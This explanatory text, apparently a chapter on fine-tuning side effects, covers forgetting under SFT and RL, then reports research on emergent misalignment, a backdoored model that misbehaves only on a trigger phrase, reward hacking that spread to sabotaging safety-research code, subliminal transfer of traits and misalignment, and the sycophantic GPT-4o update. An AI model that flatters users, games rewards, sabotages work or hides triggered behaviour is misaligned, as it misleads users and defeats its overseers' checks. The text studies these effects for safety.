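The loss is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a serious mistake. Suppose a comment has 100 tokens, and one of them is the "not" in "this is not plagiarism". If the other 99 tokens have a loss of 0.1 each and "not" has a loss of 3, the average is 0.129, which looks excellent. But a loss of 3 means the model gives "not" a probability of only 5 percent.

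### Forgetting

When training on a new task badly damages older abilities, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, produced an extreme case with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that processes images. They trained it to reassemble pictures cut into nine shuffled squares, then tested whether it could still find an object in a photo from a description:

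| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 88.8% |
| SFT on bare answers | 200 | 53% | 6.1% |
| SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 70% | 74.2% |
| SFT on correct answers sampled during RL | 2,670 | 70% | 84.6% |
| RL with GRPO | 27,360 | 66% | 88.4% |

RL did almost no damage but took far more steps. SFT on answers collected during the RL run also did fairly little damage, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the training algorithm.

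The best-known explanation comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor* (2025). They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO, an RL method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As RL improved the new skill, the old scores hardly changed. SFT also improved the new skill but lowered the old scores, most sharply when the new skill was maths.

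The researchers then looked for a measurement that would predict how much a network forgets, using a small image network that took far less computation to train. The network first learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. Fine-tuning then taught it only to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

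The toy model shows why RL tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose a teacher accepts either "unclear" or "long" after "Your essay is", and training cuts the probability of "brilliant" to 0.01. The original model gave "unclear" a probability of 0.245 and "long" 0.090. RL rewards both words equally but samples "unclear" more often, so in the ideal case it preserves their ratio, and "unclear" rises to 0.724 and "long" to 0.266. If every SFT example used "long", the model could end up giving "unclear" 0.01 and "long" 0.98. Both models produce a criticism 99 percent of the time, but the divergence from the original is 2.43 after RL and 3.36 after SFT.

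Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea by working out which correct labels for the digits were closest to the network's original answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The researchers say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

### Later tests of "RL's Razor"

Other groups confirmed that models trained with RL often forget less, but found KL divergence a weaker predictor of forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer general-knowledge questions, SFT raised its score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually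 made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from training on the model's own answers.

Across their runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for only about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. Higher divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. A 1-billion-weight Llama model lost 34.6 points with a divergence of 39.3, but 28.9 points with a divergence of 48.4. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that divergence didn't fully predict forgetting, and that RL preserved more of the original model's internal circuits than SFT did.

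One likely reason is that the measurement covers the wrong prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that forgetting depends on how far the answers to *old* tasks have moved. The divergence on a new task can stand in for this only if the tasks are similar. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent and very different image tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts:

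| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, a GRPO variant | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning also causes forgetting when the tasks differ enough. One method for reducing it penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped.

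Joshi and colleagues challenge the claim by showing that SFT need not cause much forgetting. They compared two SFT runs on tool use with different learning rates and batch sizes. The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. They also repeated the Llama experiment in which Chen and colleagues had found a 38.5-point drop after SFT. With better settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

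This weakens the case for RL as the only safe method, but training on the model's own answers still had an advantage on the bar exam, the hardest task. SFT gained 23.3 points there and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while on-policy self-distillation, which uses a copy of the model as its teacher, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Gentle SFT may work because it keeps KL divergence small, but Joshi and colleagues didn't measure the divergence.

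For the school tool, the easiest remedy is a lower learning rate with small batches. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with a learning rate in the middle of the range, then lowering it if scores on old abilities fall by more than 2 points and raising it if they don't. This method took four runs per task instead of 21 and found the best settings for two of their three tasks.

The developer can also change the examples. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass and trained it on the correct ones, which caused little or no forgetting. Answers sampled only once, before training, gave less protection. If another model has to write the answers, a closely related one may be safer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model.

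Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can forget. In a *collision*, a few training tokens strongly contradict what the model confidently predicts, and filtering out those tokens helps. In *erosion*, thousands of weak conflicts slowly push the model towards a different way of answering, and it helps to give the new task its own answer format, such as a fixed heading above every essay comment.

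### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's apparent character. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave *misaligned* answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model.

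The most informative control also used insecure code, but in its requests the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Someone who wanted to harm the user might write the answers in the first dataset, while a helpful teacher would write those in the second. A weight change that makes malicious characters more probable therefore lowers the loss much less on the second dataset than on the first.

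OpenAI researchers found direct evidence for this account in June 2025. They compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after such training and found several that resembled personas, or types of character. The most important one was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also largely restored normal behaviour.

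Later experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data, collecting eight answers to each of 168 prompts from outside those subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time.

The size of the effect varies a lot with details that seem minor. When *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reformatted the training prompts without changing their content, the effect shrank by 52.5 percent on average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate also depends on the judge, the cut-off score and the choice of questions. Its benchmark instead measures how eight behaviours change from the original model, with harmless fine-tunes as controls. Models with similar overall rates differed in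 which behaviours had changed, and a model with a low rate could still have a large shift in one of them.

Ordinary tests can miss the problem. Betley and colleagues trained another version to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when the phrase was present, but the rate was below 0.1 percent without it. The model would have looked normal to a developer who didn't know the phrase.

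### Inoculation prompting

The control with the security class suggests a remedy. In *inoculation prompting*, which two research groups described in October 2025, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You write insecure code", to the training prompts. The instruction is left out when the model is in use.

A likely reason it works is that the instruction narrows the gap between probability and target. Suppose the model gives an insecure line of code a probability of 0.2 under an ordinary prompt and 0.9 when the prompt asks for insecure code. The gap is −0.8 in the first case and −0.1 in the second, so the second update is much smaller. What the model does learn is also partly tied to the instruction. One drawback is that a later prompt resembling the instruction can still bring out the behaviour.

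Anthropic tested the idea in November 2025 on *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task. A model learned to cheat on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, and then became misaligned more broadly, even sabotaging code for safety research. When Anthropic changed the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated on nearly every task, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent.

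In the same study, ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the misaligned model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. A developer whose model will run code or use tools therefore has to test it doing those things.

### Subliminal learning

If the school tool's developer has another model write the training comments, reading them all before use isn't always enough to prevent unintended changes. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it. They called this *subliminal learning*.

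Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano in its system prompt that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned copy more than 60 percent of the time.

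Misalignment can spread in the same way. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and used it to generate lists of numbers. They then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on lists from a normal model.

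The transfer generally failed when the two models had different starting weights, for example between GPT-4.1 nano and a Qwen model. To see why, suppose a toy model has two weights and computes a score for owls as $w_1 + 2w_2$ and a score for some number as $w_1 - w_2$.

1. Training the teacher to like owls changes its weights by (0.1, 0.2). Its owl score rises by 0.5. Its number score falls by 0.1, as a side effect.
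2. A student with the same starting weights learns to copy only the number score. Gradient descent lowers that score by 0.1 by changing the weights by (−0.05, 0.05).
3. The student's owl score changes by −0.05 + 2 × 0.05, so it rises by 0.05.

The student's owl score rises by a tenth of the teacher's increase, even though its training data never mentions owls. If the student computed its owl score as $2w_1 + w_2$ instead, the same training on numbers would lower that score by 0.05. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a single small step of gradient descent. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to copy any of the teacher's outputs can't move its weights away from the teacher's.

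Developers can't detect traits passed on through training data by inspecting the data, so they have to test the model that generates it. Training answers cause the least forgetting when they come from the model being fine-tuned or a closely related one, but a related model can also pass on an unnoticed trait from an earlier fine-tune. Using a teacher from another model family would largely block this transfer but could cause more forgetting.

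### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, endorse bad ideas and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

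OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave to each reward, but a small example shows how such a mixture can tip over. Suppose the main reward gives a frank comment 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 and 0.9:

| Share of the reward from user ratings | Frank comment | Flattering comment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Both rows use the same two scorers. RL begins to reinforce flattery once the ratings make up more than a third of the total.

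OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence, because the faulty reward relied on much the same kind of user feedback. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because the evaluation and user results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

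Late on April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the model's sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The weights had no line that OpenAI could delete to remove the sycophancy alone, so it had to give up the rest of the update too. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over behavioural problems even when the other measurements look good.

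### How this differs from a software bug

Programmers call it a *regression* when a change breaks something that used to work. Regressions can be as surprising as the failures above. For example, a programmer might make a shared function round prices to whole dollars for a sales chart and find that invoices elsewhere in the program are now wrong.

The programmer, however, can find the cause by testing earlier versions. If the invoices were right 1,000 changes ago, the programmer can test the version halfway between then and now to see which half contains the fault, then repeat the process on that half. About ten tests identify the change that broke the invoices. The programmer can then read its few lines, see the rounding and correct it. Some bugs depend on timing or on several changes at once and are much harder to find, but each part of the cause is still readable text. Similarly, xAI could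 remove an instruction from Grok's prompt once it had identified the instruction as a problem.

A developer can also search through saved copies of a model to find roughly when a behaviour appeared. But the change between two copies may be spread over billions of weights, with no readable lines to inspect. Searching the training data is more promising. The developer can leave out half of the examples, train again and see whether the problem goes away, though each attempt requires another training run. This works best when one batch of examples is responsible. It works badly for erosion, where the cause is spread over thousands of examples, and for cases like GPT-4o's, where several changes combined to cause the problem.

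Even when the search succeeds, the developer has to train the model again without the bad examples. This produces different weights, which may change other answers too, so the developer has to repeat all the tests.
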